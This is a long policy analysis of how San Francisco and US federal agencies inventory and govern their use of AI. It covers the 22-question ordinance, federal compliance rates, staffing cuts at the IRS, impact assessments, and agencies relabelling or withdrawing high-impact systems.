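San Francisco has more than 50 departments, most with their own technology staff. In 2024 Hilary Ronen, then a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, asked which AI programs the city used and found that nobody knew, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *S.F. Bill Calls for Inventory of AI Tools City Uses*. Her first proposal would have required the technology department to write an impact assessment for every program. In December 2024 the supervisors instead passed an ordinance that requires departments to answer 22 questions.

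Chapter 22J of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2024) lists twenty-two questions about AI systems for city departments to answer. They cover a system's training data, its accuracy, any bias tests and their results, the level of human oversight, and whether the technology might replace city workers. The supervisors expected departments to get the first sixteen answers from the vendor and to work out the last six themselves, including the effects on people's rights and the steps to reduce risk.

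Twenty-two answers per system is far more than New York or California asks for. The Department of Public Health reported 18 systems, so it would have needed 396 answers. More than 280 of those would have had to come from vendors who may not want to discuss their training data.

The city's exemptions are narrower on paper than New York's. A tool for internal administration is exempt only if the department uses it solely for that purpose and it doesn't affect rights, staffing decisions or the department's services. Cybersecurity tools are exempt if they involve no surveillance of the public.

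Even so, the exemption probably covers the city's largest AI project. The San Francisco Mayor's Office (2025) reported making Microsoft's Copilot Chat available to 30,000 employees, but the inventory does not list it. An employee who uses it to draft a letter about a benefits claim is doing more than internal administration, so the technology department would have to decide how strictly to apply the word "solely" in the exemption.

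The State of Connecticut's *AI Inventory* is broader than San Francisco's but much less detailed. It lists Microsoft's paid Copilot assistant, a polling tool and fraud-detection software. Entries give the vendor, the agency and about a sentence of description, but several list the agency only as "Multiple". For example, the inventory shows that the state uses identity-verification software from LexisNexis, but not which agencies run it or how often it is wrong. It also doesn't show whether Connecticut funded the work or checked what agencies submitted.

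### Who answered in San Francisco

San Francisco's AI inventory had to be complete by 19 January 2026. In an opinion piece for The Voice of San Francisco soon afterwards, Shum Preston, a former communications director at the California Department of Justice, counted only eight departments with entries. Public Health listed 18 systems, including tools for detecting strokes and concealed weapons, the Public Utilities Commission listed a dozen, and the police listed six. Public Works, Planning, Building Inspection and the Department of Technology itself listed none.

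Preston concluded that about 85 percent of departments had "reported nothing", which goes slightly further than the data support. Each row in the city's dataset is a technology, so the dataset doesn't distinguish a department that truthfully answered "none" from one that ignored the request. The Department of Technology's best-known AI tools are for cybersecurity, which the ordinance exempts. Planning or Public Works might also have only exempt tools, though it would be surprising if that were true of more than 40 departments. California avoids this problem by publishing the name of every agency that responds.

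The count may also be out of date. The first catalogue record of the City and County of San Francisco's *San Francisco AI Use Inventory (Chapter 22J)* (2025) dates from 19 July 2025, the day the ordinance required the city to begin publishing. The record lists 15 January 2026 as the date of first publication, four days before the final deadline.

The City and County of San Francisco last modified the dataset on 6 August 2026, according to the current record. In the description, the city still calls the inventory "preliminary" and promises a comprehensive version "by January 2026". The city may have added departments without rewriting the description, or changed only a few cells.

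San Francisco therefore had only a partial list at the final deadline. If the description is accurate, the inventory was still incomplete well after the law required it to cover all the AI the city uses. Preston complains of missing departments and thin information, but he doesn't name a system that a department wrongly left out.

Preston also wrongly describes reporting as voluntary. The ordinance states that each department "shall" complete the inventory. He quotes the city's chief information officer, Michael Makstman, as saying there is "no gavel to bang on the table", but Makstman said that to the Chronicle in 2024, before the supervisors voted, about how he would carry out the bill if it passed. The remark fairly described his own position, since the technology staff in other departments don't report to him.

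The supervisors hold the power to press a department to comply. Anyone who thinks a department has left out a tool can notify Makstman in writing, and the department then has 30 days to correct the omission. Every quarter Makstman must report any valid complaints that departments have not resolved, and the supervisors must schedule a hearing within 60 days where the department head explains how the department will comply. The Controller, the city's chief financial officer, must also confirm to the supervisors in writing each year which departments complied.

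This is a more serious enforcement system than either state has, but a complaint still requires someone outside the department to know about the missing tool. An ordinary resident probably wouldn't, though a city employee or a union might, and the union that represents many city workers supported the bill. The Controller's letter could settle which of the missing departments had nothing to declare, but only if the Controller's staff do more than count the forms.

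### Staff, money and purchasing in San Francisco

The work Chapter 22J requires is partly funded. In 2024 Makstman was planning to hire an emerging-technologies director to help with the AI workload, and by August 2025 the city had one. According to the City and County of San Francisco's *Information & Communications Technology Plan* (2026), the Emerging Technologies division carries out the ordinance, trains staff, supplies AI tools and works with departments on engineering projects. The division is also supposed to publish a citywide AI strategy and policy by the end of 2026.

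The ordinance provides no money for the departments that have to answer the questions, so any funding would have to come through the budget. Someone in Public Health had to follow up with the vendors of 18 products, and a new director based elsewhere could have given only limited help with that.

The results fit this division of labor fairly well. The city has a form, a dataset, staff guidance and a web page, all of which a central team can produce, but it lacks returns from many departments. However, the three departments with the most entries in Preston's account are also large and use a lot of specialized technology, so the pattern could reflect where AI is used as much as who had time to report it.

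In 2025 a civil grand jury, a panel of residents that reviews local government, recommended that San Francisco's Department of Technology propose changes to streamline the 22 questions on the inventory form. The Mayor's Office accepted this in August 2025 and set a target of 30 June 2026 for the proposal. A shorter form would probably get more responses. The questions most likely to slow departments down are about training data and bias tests, because vendors have the answers, but those questions are also among the most useful to anyone worried about a system's effects.

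The same grand jury recommended that the Department of Technology use the finished inventory to state whether the city should keep buying each technology or switch vendors. The city refused, calling the recommendation unwarranted or unreasonable. It said that many purchases already go through a technology and surveillance review, and that it wanted to avoid "additional administrative burden". It agreed only to develop a framework for judging whether an AI tool is worth its cost, and left each department to decide how well its own tools work.

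Because of that refusal, San Francisco's inventory is unlikely to pass the fourth test. A purchasing officer can renew a contract without opening the dataset, and a department that reports a system with poor accuracy or no bias testing faces no automatic consequence. The supervisors can still ask about a system after reading its entry.

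## US federal agencies before and after central tracking

Federal agencies allow a better comparison than California, New York State and San Francisco, which wrote different rules. A gap in one of those inventories could come from the definition, the checks, the budget or the agencies themselves. The White House gave federal agencies similar duties in 2019–2020 and again in 2024, and outsiders can trace little dedicated funding in either period. Stanford researchers, including the law professor Daniel Ho, searched the public record after each round. Far more agencies filed their paperwork in 2024.

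### The duties of 2019 and 2020

President Trump's February 2019 order on American leadership in AI required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for regulating AI. His December 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government required most civilian agencies to publish a yearly inventory of the AI they used. In the AI in Government Act of 2020, Congress also required the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, to create a job category for AI and estimate how many AI workers each agency needed.

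Lawrence and colleagues split the three laws into 45 separate instructions and searched in October and November 2022 for evidence that the government had carried out each one. Their rules favored the government because they counted late work as done and usually marked an instruction as unknown, rather than failed, when it produced no public document.

| Law | Instructions | Verified as done | Unknown | Not done |
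|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order on AI leadership | 23 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| 2020 order on trustworthy AI | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 26 | 7 |

The paper's abstract gives the verified share as "fewer than 40 percent"; more precisely, it was 12 of 45, or 27 percent. One of the seven known failures was the estimate of AI staffing needs, so the government had set these duties without a figure that would have helped show whether agencies had the people to do them.

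Deadlines alone seem to have made little difference. The researchers could verify that agencies had carried out 7 of the 26 instructions with a deadline (27 percent) and 5 of the 19 without one (26 percent). Deadlines did make failures easier to see, because all seven known failures had one. The White House's Office of Management and Budget also missed its deadline, publishing its guidance on regulating AI in November 2020, more than a year late. The agencies' plans depended on that guidance.

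Those plans were due in May 2021. Eighteen months later, Lawrence and colleagues found published plans from only 5 of 41 agencies. The best came from the Department of Health and Human Services, which identified 11 statutes that gave it some authority over AI and 10 regulatory barriers. The Energy Department wrote "None" throughout its plan.

The figure of 41 is an estimate. A White House committee was supposed to decide which agencies had to file, but it published no list, and the researchers got no answer when they asked one of its members. They counted the cabinet-level agencies with regulatory powers, the 19 independent regulators and the US Agency for International Development. Some of the 36 missing agencies may not have been required to file a plan, and their officials would have had trouble finding out whether they were.

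Agencies did better on the inventories, though the rate depends on which agencies are counted. Among those with a documented use of AI, 47 percent had no inventory, compared with 62 percent of the 125 agencies and sub-agencies with more than 400 employees.

Published inventories were also incomplete. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory left out the system that Customs and Border Protection uses to match travelers' faces against photographs at the border. The agency clearly wasn't hiding the system, since it had published six privacy assessments of it and built a website about it. More likely, the people who compiled the inventory either did not use the privacy paperwork or interpreted the definition differently.

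The Energy Department listed 45 AI uses from three of its offices, although a fourth had advertised more than 60 AI projects in 2020. Each of the three had named one person as the contact for all its entries. Lawrence and colleagues think it plausible that other offices reported nothing because they had assigned nobody to the task.

The researchers released their findings in December 2022, and at least eight agencies then posted an inventory or an explanation. Publicity may have prompted some of these postings, as it probably did in California.

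It is unclear whether the duties of 2019 and 2020 were unfunded. Lawrence and colleagues wrote that agencies may see these duties as "unfunded mandates", but did not examine budgets. They recommended clearer instructions, more senior leadership and, if low capacity was the cause, more money from Congress.

### What changed in 2024

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and the Office of Management and Budget's memo of March 2024 provided much of the clarity and leadership, but little money. Every covered agency had to name a Chief AI Officer by 27 May 2024 and, by 24 September, publish either a plan for complying with the memo or a written statement that it did not use AI and did not expect to.

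In 2022, nobody could tell whether an agency that published nothing had no AI or had ignored the order. Requiring agencies without AI to say so fixed this. From 2024, an agency that published nothing had missed a requirement, unless its parent department had filed on its behalf.

The Office of Management and Budget appointed a director of AI, gave agencies a template for their plans, and told them to post AI documents at a standard web address. The White House listed the agencies' officers and plans on AI.gov, which made missing ones easier to notice, although the list covered only 69 agencies.

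Wang and colleagues searched for the plans on 20 October 2024, less than four weeks after the deadline. Of the 35 agencies they treated as large, 30 (86 percent) had filed either a plan or a statement that they had no AI to cover. Of all 86 agencies that are not part of a larger one, 55 (64 percent) had filed, 42 with plans and 13 with statements.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, separately reviewed 13 AI management and staffing requirements with deadlines in March 2024 and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them.

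### Who did the work

Of the 80 publicly named Chief AI Officers, 71 (89 percent) also held another role. At least 23 were also their agency's chief information officer and 12 its chief data officer. Some held three titles. The Federal Trade Commission's officer, who was responsible for information, data and AI, told a reporter that combining the roles made sense because the duties overlap.

The Justice Department was the only agency to appoint a Chief AI Officer from outside government, a computer science professor. Wang and colleagues found technology experience outside government for 45 of the 80 officers, but only a minority had worked specifically on AI. One officer told them that the officers' council had too little knowledge of AI.

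Budget requests were small, and 94 of the 266 agencies (about 35 percent) discussed AI in theirs for fiscal year 2025. The rest include small bureaus whose parent department might have asked on their behalf, and the researchers found budget documents for only 240 agencies.

Agencies outside the Defense Department that asked for money to run their Chief AI Officer's office requested $270,000 on average, about the cost of one employee at the rate the California Department of Technology used for its inventory staff. The Transportation Department asked for a little over $500,000 and four posts. Defense's AI office dates from 2022 and does far more than governance, so including its $435 million request would distort the average.

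None of this money could have paid for the compliance plans. Fiscal year 2025 began on 1 October 2024, a week after the plans were due. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), agencies start preparing a budget about a year and a half before the fiscal year begins. For fiscal year 2025, that was spring 2023, months before Biden's order created the duty. Agencies had to write their plans with the staff and budgets they already had, and several officers told Wang and colleagues that they had no immediate budget or headcount for a new office.

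Eight large agencies filed late, including the Commerce Department, whose plan called AI governance "broadly unfunded," and the Justice Department, despite its outside hire. These cases are too few to show much about whether funding affected lateness.

The 86 percent figure is therefore good evidence that a central office can get a large agency to produce a document without new money. Wang's team is more cautious about the cause, noting that public attention to AI had also risen sharply, which makes the improvement hard to attribute to any one change. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, as Lawrence's team was finishing its search.

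### How far the comparison holds

The plans that 12 percent of agencies published in 2022 were a different kind of document from those that 86 percent published in 2024, though Wang and colleagues compare the two figures. The earlier plans were about regulating AI in the wider economy, and the guidance behind them excluded the government's own use. To write one, an agency had to search its statutes for legal authority over a technology that many of its lawyers had probably never dealt with. The 2024 plans covered the agency's own AI, and most of the template was about structures and intentions.

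The groups of agencies also differ. Lawrence's 41 included all 19 independent regulators, some of them small. Wang's 35 were the 24 large agencies listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act and 11 others with at least 1,000 employees.

The 2022 inventories are a closer match for the 2024 plans because both covered an agency's own use of AI. In 2022, 16 of 37 large agencies (43 percent) had published an inventory, counting each department together with its bureaus. By that comparison, the filing rate doubled, a big improvement but much smaller than a sevenfold increase. The comparison is still imperfect because an inventory takes more work than a plan.

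The most direct comparison comes from the agencies' AI inventories. In late 2022, Lawrence and colleagues found 17 inventories that covered a whole agency or department, a few of which declared no AI. Brookings counted 21 agencies reporting uses in 2023 and 41 in 2025. Wider coverage and more AI probably explain part of that rise.

The difference in timing strengthens the 2024 result, because Wang's team checked for compliance only 26 days after the deadline, while Lawrence's team checked 18 months after the deadline for regulatory plans and about eight months after the deadline for inventories.

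The bigger problem is that a published plan is only a promise. Wang and colleagues reconstructed the government's template from phrases that agencies had copied into their plans, turned it into 58 yes-or-no indicators, and scored all 42 plans against them. Agencies were much better at reporting that something existed than at explaining how it would work:

| What the plan included | Plans (of 42) |
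|---|---|
| An AI governance body | 37 |
| The results expected from that body | 32 |
| How the body would achieve them | 14 |
| A process for collecting inventory entries | 31 |
| Measures to make the entries complete | 21 |
| Internal guidance on generative AI | 25 |
| Safeguards for generative AI | 14 |
| How those safeguards work | 9 |

The memo did not require agencies to answer every item in the template, so a short plan could be compliant. An agency may have had good safeguards and left them out. But if the template was meant to make agencies think through the work, most did only part of it. For example, the State Department told staff that a person must review everything generative AI produces, a rule that is very hard to check in a department that size.

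Twenty-eight plans identified barriers to responsible use of AI. Lack of money was common, especially among small agencies, as were a shortage of skilled staff, slow security approval for cloud services and poor data. The Treasury Department complained that guidance on what counts as AI kept changing. Clearer rules had not settled the definition, and the guidance still did not specify whether a bureau had to file separately from its parent department. 173 smaller agencies and bureaus relied on a parent's plan, which saved them work but left their particular problems out of public view.

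### The 2025 inventories

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. His administration replaced the memo in April but kept the Chief AI Officers and the inventories. In the 2025 inventories, Brookings counted more than 3,600 uses of AI, up from 710 in 2023. Five large agencies account for over half of them. The 11 small agencies that took part reported about five uses each, compared with an average of 211 at large agencies. Small agencies may need less AI for their missions, although Brookings suspects that uneven capacity also contributes.

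Agencies marked 445 of the uses as high-impact. Among the high-impact systems already in operation, more than 85 percent lacked at least some of the required information on managing risk. This measure is stricter than the one Das and colleagues used when they counted 45 percent of impact descriptions as blank, because a single gap makes an entry incomplete and an answer of "in process" counts as a gap. Agencies had until April 2026 to put the safeguards in place, so a gap did not necessarily mean that an agency was in breach.

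The inventories are also inconsistent. Two offices in the Justice Department listed what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one called it high-impact. Within Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement decided that systems were not high-impact if their output was not the "principal basis" for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection marked similar systems as high-impact. Some offices listed ordinary statistical software as AI.

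A central reviewer with time to compare entries could have caught the prisoner tool. The Office of Management and Budget could have made such comparisons easier, but the combined federal files for 2023 and 2024 left out the identification numbers that would let a reader follow a system from year to year. AI.gov no longer has its catalogue of officers, plans and inventories. Agencies still have to publish, but anyone checking which ones have not must again search each agency's site.

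Brookings also found that federal agencies advertised more than 56,000 technical jobs between 2016 and March 2026, and that about 1,600 of the listings, just under 3 percent, mentioned AI skills. The annual number reached 318 in 2024, during a hiring drive that Biden's order set off. Since the start of 2025, agencies have advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly require AI expertise.

Job listings are a rough measure because they do not show how many people agencies hired, and many of the jobs involve building AI rather than overseeing it. Still, reported uses of AI rose by 69 percent in a year when agencies were recruiting fewer people who understood the technology. Many of the specialists hired in 2024 were easy to dismiss when the administration began cutting the workforce in early 2025 because they were still on probation. Nobody has published a count of how many left.

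### What staff cuts did at the tax agency

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is the best-documented case of an agency losing most of its AI governance staff. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is an audit of the agency's AI conducted from April 2024 to March 2026, a period that included the staff cuts.

The IRS set up an AI governance team in 2024. The team wrote instructions for the inventory, presented the rules to other offices and reviewed each entry, meeting the people responsible for a system when its entry was unclear. GAO does not report a budget for the team, but an agency with dedicated staff and contractors was better placed than one relying only on an officer who also had other duties.

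Between January and May 2025 the team lost over three-quarters of its staff, including contractors. It suspended its quality reviews and began accepting partial entries, some with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit. Officials told GAO that they would rather have a partial entry than none. That was a sensible choice for a team that small, because even a bare entry shows that a system exists, but such an entry has too little information to judge the system's risk.

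The inventory grew from 10 entries in August 2022 to 126 by June 2025. GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 of the 126. More than a quarter did not describe the expected benefit. Nearly a tenth left out whether the system was active or what stage it had reached.

Other systems were missing altogether. The IRS had not listed the AI that its contractor ID.me used to verify taxpayers' identities, including through biometrics, because officials did not know the service involved AI. The agency's criminal investigators had left out several tools that gather online information for building cases. They knew about the governance process but not that it applied to contractors' tools, and the agency's policy did not say so explicitly.

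These omissions had more to do with unclear instructions than with the staff cuts. The IRS was also already slow to record projects, and 43 of the AI projects it started before August 2022 did not appear in its internal inventory until 2023 or later. GAO did not measure the error rate before the cuts, so it is impossible to say how many of the 62 faulty entries the governance team would have fixed. There is better evidence that losing staff led the agency to stop checking entries.

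The cuts also reached people whose jobs had nothing to do with AI governance. The procurement office lost over 40 percent of its staff in May and June 2025, and about 80 percent of the agency's AI uses involved some contracting. Officials had not searched existing contracts for AI, leaving thousands of documents unexamined. The agency had already bought software that can search the full text of its contracts and had listed it in the AI inventory, but as of May 2025 the procurement office had no plans to use it for this purpose. Someone who knew about both the inventory and the software might have filled part of the gap in a few days.

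The IRS estimated that its two main AI units spent over $58 million on AI in fiscal year 2024. One of them, the research and analytics unit, expected to spend $32 million in fiscal year 2026, more than the year before. An agency can therefore have a substantial AI budget but too few people to keep an accurate list of what it buys.

Better records could have saved some of that money. Two parts of the IRS had separately built AI tools to analyze the same tax form. Officials behind one tool told GAO that if an inventory had existed when they began, they could have considered building on the other. Avoiding such duplication is a practical reason for an agency to maintain its inventory even when nobody outside is checking.

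Outsiders would have noticed little of this, because a published inventory can look much the same whether or not anyone checked it. The IRS also reports through the Treasury Department, which publishes one inventory for all its bureaus, and the rules let agencies withhold sensitive systems and some research. In December 2024 the public could see 49 of the 107 uses on the IRS's internal list.

In February 2026 the IRS issued a new policy that explains when contractors' AI falls under the rules and brings back independent expert review for high-impact systems. It has also accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, including a full quality check of inventory entries and a plan for filling gaps in AI skills. Officials had said they could not plan for those gaps until the Treasury and the IRS finished their strategic plans. Meanwhile, the agency was under a hiring freeze, and a government-wide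 rule allowed it to hire at most one new employee for every four who left.

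## Impact assessments and risk safeguards

Unlike an inventory entry, an impact assessment has to establish whether a risky system works, whom it might harm and who accepts responsibility for it. US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to finish assessments and other safeguards for their high-impact systems, or stop using them. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported meeting the deadline for 90 systems. Other agencies cut the number of systems that needed safeguards, and five departments had posted nothing new when reporters checked.

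### The steps of an assessment

Suppose a benefits office that follows the federal memo's rules plans to buy software that ranks claims by fraud risk. It first has to decide whether the software is high-impact, which depends on how caseworkers would use the score. The score may not be a "principal basis" for any decision if they investigate every claim from scratch, but it almost certainly is if a high score stops payments. The office needs a lawyer to interpret the definition and a manager who knows the daily work, and most departments have both.

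The office then asks the vendor what data it used to build the software and how well the software performed. The office may have no right to the answers unless its purchasing staff wrote that right into the contract. This is a common problem. Brookings found that contractors had worked on 72 percent of the deployed federal systems whose inventory entries gave details of their development.

Testing requires the scarcest skills. According to the Office of Management and Budget, an agency that can't see a product's code, model or data may query the product and study the outputs, or give the vendor test data and collect the results. With the second method, the vendor tests its own product.

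Suppose the office tries the software on 1,000 old claims, 50 of them fraudulent. The software flags 100 claims, including 40 of the fraudulent ones. It catches 80 percent of the fraud and wrongly flags 60 of the 950 honest claimants, or about 6 percent. But 15 of those 60 are among the 100 honest claimants who needed an interpreter, an error rate of 15 percent, compared with about 5 percent for the other honest claimants. To discover this, the office needs reliable outcomes for past claims, a record of who needed an interpreter, and an employee who thinks to compare the groups.

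The office must also let users and the public give feedback "where appropriate". An online form might satisfy this rule, but a claimant who doesn't know that software flagged the claim has little reason to fill it in. President Biden's version of the memo required a plain-language public notice about each system. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), which compares the two versions, lists the notice among the requirements that the Trump administration dropped.

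Next, an employee who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. The official needs only the authority to sign, but a useful review takes expertise. Biden's memo assigned the review to the Chief AI Officer or an advisory board. Any uninvolved employee can now do it, which makes a reviewer easier to find, but that person may know little about AI.

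The public sees little of this work. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to answer nine questions on risk for each deployed high-impact system in their inventories. Seven are multiple choice, one is a tick list, and only one requires a written description, of potential impacts. Agencies report whether they have completed an assessment but do not have to publish it. The Labor Department keeps its assessment forms in a "secure repository", according to the federal technology news site FedScoop.

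The office has to repeat the assessment periodically, and after any change that makes the earlier findings misleading. That change could be a software update or a decision to use the same score for a different benefit. Someone therefore has to follow the vendor's updates for as long as the office uses the product.

Langevin argues that agencies need procurement, privacy and programme specialists for this work as well as technical experts, and that small agencies will struggle to find them. The General Services Administration, which manages much of the government's shared technology and purchasing, has a team that reviews potential high-impact uses. The far smaller Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency was still working out the procedures for its AI governance body.

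### The deadline of 3 April 2026

The Office of Management and Budget gave agencies 365 days to document the safeguards. Biden's March 2024 memo had already imposed ones similar to most of these. *AI in Action*, by the federal chief information officer (Martorana, 2025), reports that by 16 December 2024 agencies had completed assessments for more than 80 percent of the systems that affected rights or safety, and independent evaluations for more than 70 percent. Nearly half of the systems that affected rights had a process for appealing or opting out. The White House also granted extensions to some agencies.

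The 2025 inventories looked much worse, with gaps in the entries for over 85 percent of deployed high-impact systems. But that figure includes every system with at least one gap, while Martorana counted each safeguard separately. Agencies were also answering a new set of questions, and some may have done work they did not report. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policy, told FedScoop that VA had published more about its safeguards in 2024 than in 2025.

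MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that none of the FBI's nine high-impact AI uses had a completed impact assessment when the Justice Department published its 2025 inventory.

After the deadline, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done, and published the answers in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The main results were:

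| Agency | What it had done | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Answered the nine risk questions for 90 deployed uses; moved four others out of deployment | Nothing reported |
| Labor | Posted an updated inventory with one high-impact use | Nothing reported |
| NASA | Posted an updated inventory with one high-impact use | Independent review; monitoring still in progress |
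| State | Retired one high-impact pilot | Information on appeals for its two other high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact | Some safeguards for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact | Nothing, because the rule no longer applied |
| General Services Administration | Published an inventory | Risk levels for every use |
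| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Posted no update | Not known |

VA completed by far the most entries, at 90. Together with its four withdrawals, these add up to the 94 systems for which Das and colleagues found it had left the description of potential impacts blank. The answers don't show how thorough the assessments were, because a department can tick "yes" for a careful study or a poor one.

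A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, although NASA's inventory listed the independent review as unfinished. By a strict reading of the memo, NASA should have stopped using the system until the review was finished. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short, but it did not name them.

The survey results include no budgets or staff numbers, so they can't show whether better-funded agencies did better. Of the five departments that posted nothing, Commerce had already described AI governance as "broadly unfunded", and Homeland Security had been in a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept the shutdown as an excuse because the department had known about the deadline for a year.

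### What inspectors found

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments, had checked the published answers in two places. At VA, clinicians were using two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, to help write patient records. Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) reported in June that the department had not classified either as high-impact. According to VA OIG (2026), the inspector general's office had already warned the department in January that the tools posed a risk to patients.

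VA therefore did well on the systems it had identified but left out two chatbots that arguably mattered as much. Clinicians could use them for patient records without the testing, monitoring and training that the memo requires for high-impact AI. FedScoop reported that the inspectors found VA's AI leaders had put quick access ahead of "safeguards deemed impractical" and had compared generative AI to a search engine. The leaders had also not coordinated effectively with VA's patient safety centre. The inspectors finished analysing their evidence in February, two months before the deadline.

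Inspectors at the Agriculture Department asked for records showing how it had classified eight AI uses that looked high-impact. The chief information officer's staff had either not done the reviews or not documented them, according to USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026). The department had appointed a Chief AI Officer and published its compliance plan, strategy and inventory on schedule, but it had not updated its policies for AI, written one on generative AI or put the high-impact safeguards in place.

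The inspectors concluded that USDA had put adopting AI ahead of governing it. In its compliance plan, USDA cited "limited dedicated funding and resources", which it said raised the risk of improper deployments. Both explanations could be true, since a department with little money for AI still chooses how much of it to spend on checks. The plan's wording suggests that governance was partly funded at best.

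The department agreed to all four of the inspectors' recommendations. It promised to require an impact assessment form for every AI use by 30 September 2026 and to finish reviewing its technology policies by the end of the year.

### Reclassification

An agency that relabels a system as not high-impact no longer has to apply the minimum safeguards to it. The 2025 federal inventories contain 110 AI uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 32 had lost their risk label, eight had gained one, and 175 had kept theirs.

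Some relabelling is sensible. The Energy Department's two uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. If researchers use Copilot for ordinary office work, the first label was probably a mistake. VA's clinicians used a similar product on patient records, which is why the label has to depend on how a product is used. The memo encourages agencies to look for extra risks, so they also have reason to apply labels broadly at first and correct them later.

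The Environmental Protection Agency and the Energy Department both relabelled systems around the deadline for completing safeguards. They may have done so because they could not finish the safeguards in time. The timing doesn't prove this, since a deadline also makes officials recheck their lists, but it makes their reasons for relabelling more important.

More than half of the 32 downgrades that Brookings found relied on the argument that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. The Department of Health and Human Services used this argument repeatedly. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reports just two high-impact uses among the department's nearly 450, both still in development. Another 13 were presumed high-impact but determined not to be.

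One of the 13 was a tool for reading reports about the safety of migrant children whom the government had released from its care. The 2024 inventory described a similar tool that would also recommend which reports staff should handle first. The 2025 entry mentions only extracting facts from the reports and checking that they are complete. The lower label is reasonable if the department dropped the ranking function. But if it only shortened the description, an untested ranking could be making children with urgent cases wait behind others. The department did not answer FedScoop's questions.

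The department also wrote that the team reviewing these reports was understaffed. That weakens the argument for the lower label, which depends on someone checking the tool's output properly. An agency might make that argument in good faith when it has enough reviewers, then lose reviewers and keep the label.

In an August 2026 memo, the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's human resources agency, told agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is usually not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the result. Its chief information officer said the memo was for "overly cautious" agencies that had treated any AI in hiring as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the clearer instructions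 but objected that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates could have a large effect on who gets hired and still not be subject to the safeguards.

Anex-Ries is right that an AI output's influence on a decision matters more than who signs it. An official with ten applications can review each one independently, but an official with 500 and a ranked list will probably start at the top and may never reach the bottom. Will reported in October 2026 that an Agriculture Department technology official had called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (*Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If agencies can't spare people to check AI output, the output becomes the principal basis for the decision, whatever label they chose.

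To guard against abuse, the memo requires agencies to publish a summary of each determination and the reason for it. Homeland Security did this unevenly when it updated its inventory in July 2026, more than three months late. It explained that one visa database was only an advanced search tool. But it gave no reason for downgrading a Customs and Border Protection system for checking travelers' identities on their phones, and it erased its previously published answers about risk. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) also identified one change in the other direction, a Transportation Security Administration screening tool newly labelled high-impact.

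### Withdrawal

An agency can also take a system out of use, move it back to a pilot or remove its entry. The memo requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI that lacks the safeguards, so retirement is often the intended result. The State Department's retired pilot and VA's four withdrawals may be examples. An agency may also drop a tool because it works badly. When Homeland Security retired Hurricane Score, its tool for scoring immigrants' risk of absconding, Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that it had not helped staff as intended.

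Moving a system back to a pilot deserves more suspicion. Pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards if they are small and short and the Chief AI Officer has certified them, and people should be able to opt out where possible. In July 2026, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate reader, which the department had listed as operational since September 2025, back to a pilot and removed its answers about safeguards. Those answers had all been "in progress", so the public lost little information. But drivers can hardly opt out of a plate reader, and ICE gave no reason for the change. It may have scaled the tool back to a real trial or changed only the label.

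An agency can also list a system as being at an earlier stage than it is. The department had listed ICE's translation software, which staff use in immigration interviews, as not yet deployed. The July inventory dates its deployment to June 2025, so staff had been using a high-impact tool for about a year before the public list was corrected. The new entry is otherwise one of the better ones and includes the vendor, the risks and the steps to reduce them.

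Readers learn the least when an agency removes an entry altogether. Homeland Security deleted the entry for a Transportation Security Administration tool that sorted questions from the public, and gave no explanation. Under the reporting instructions, an agency should list a discontinued system as retired for one more year, so deleting the entry can hide a decision to discontinue the system. The most likely innocent explanation is that officials decided the tool never belonged on the list, as with most of the declarations that California agencies withdrew.

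### Waivers

A Chief AI Officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system if applying it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer has to write a risk assessment for that system, report the waiver to the White House within 30 days and renew it every year. The agency must also publish a summary.

FedScoop found only one clear waiver after the April deadline. The Energy Department had waived the independent review of a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The department had also labelled the tool as not high-impact, which would have made a waiver unnecessary, so the entry looks more like confusion or excess caution than evasion.

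Having few waivers is not necessarily a good sign. A department that wanted to avoid the work of safeguarding a system would find it easier to reclassify it as not high-impact, because a waiver takes more paperwork and names an official who decided to skip a specific safeguard. An agency that openly waives one requirement and keeps the rest may be governing its AI better than one with no waivers and a very short list of high-impact uses.

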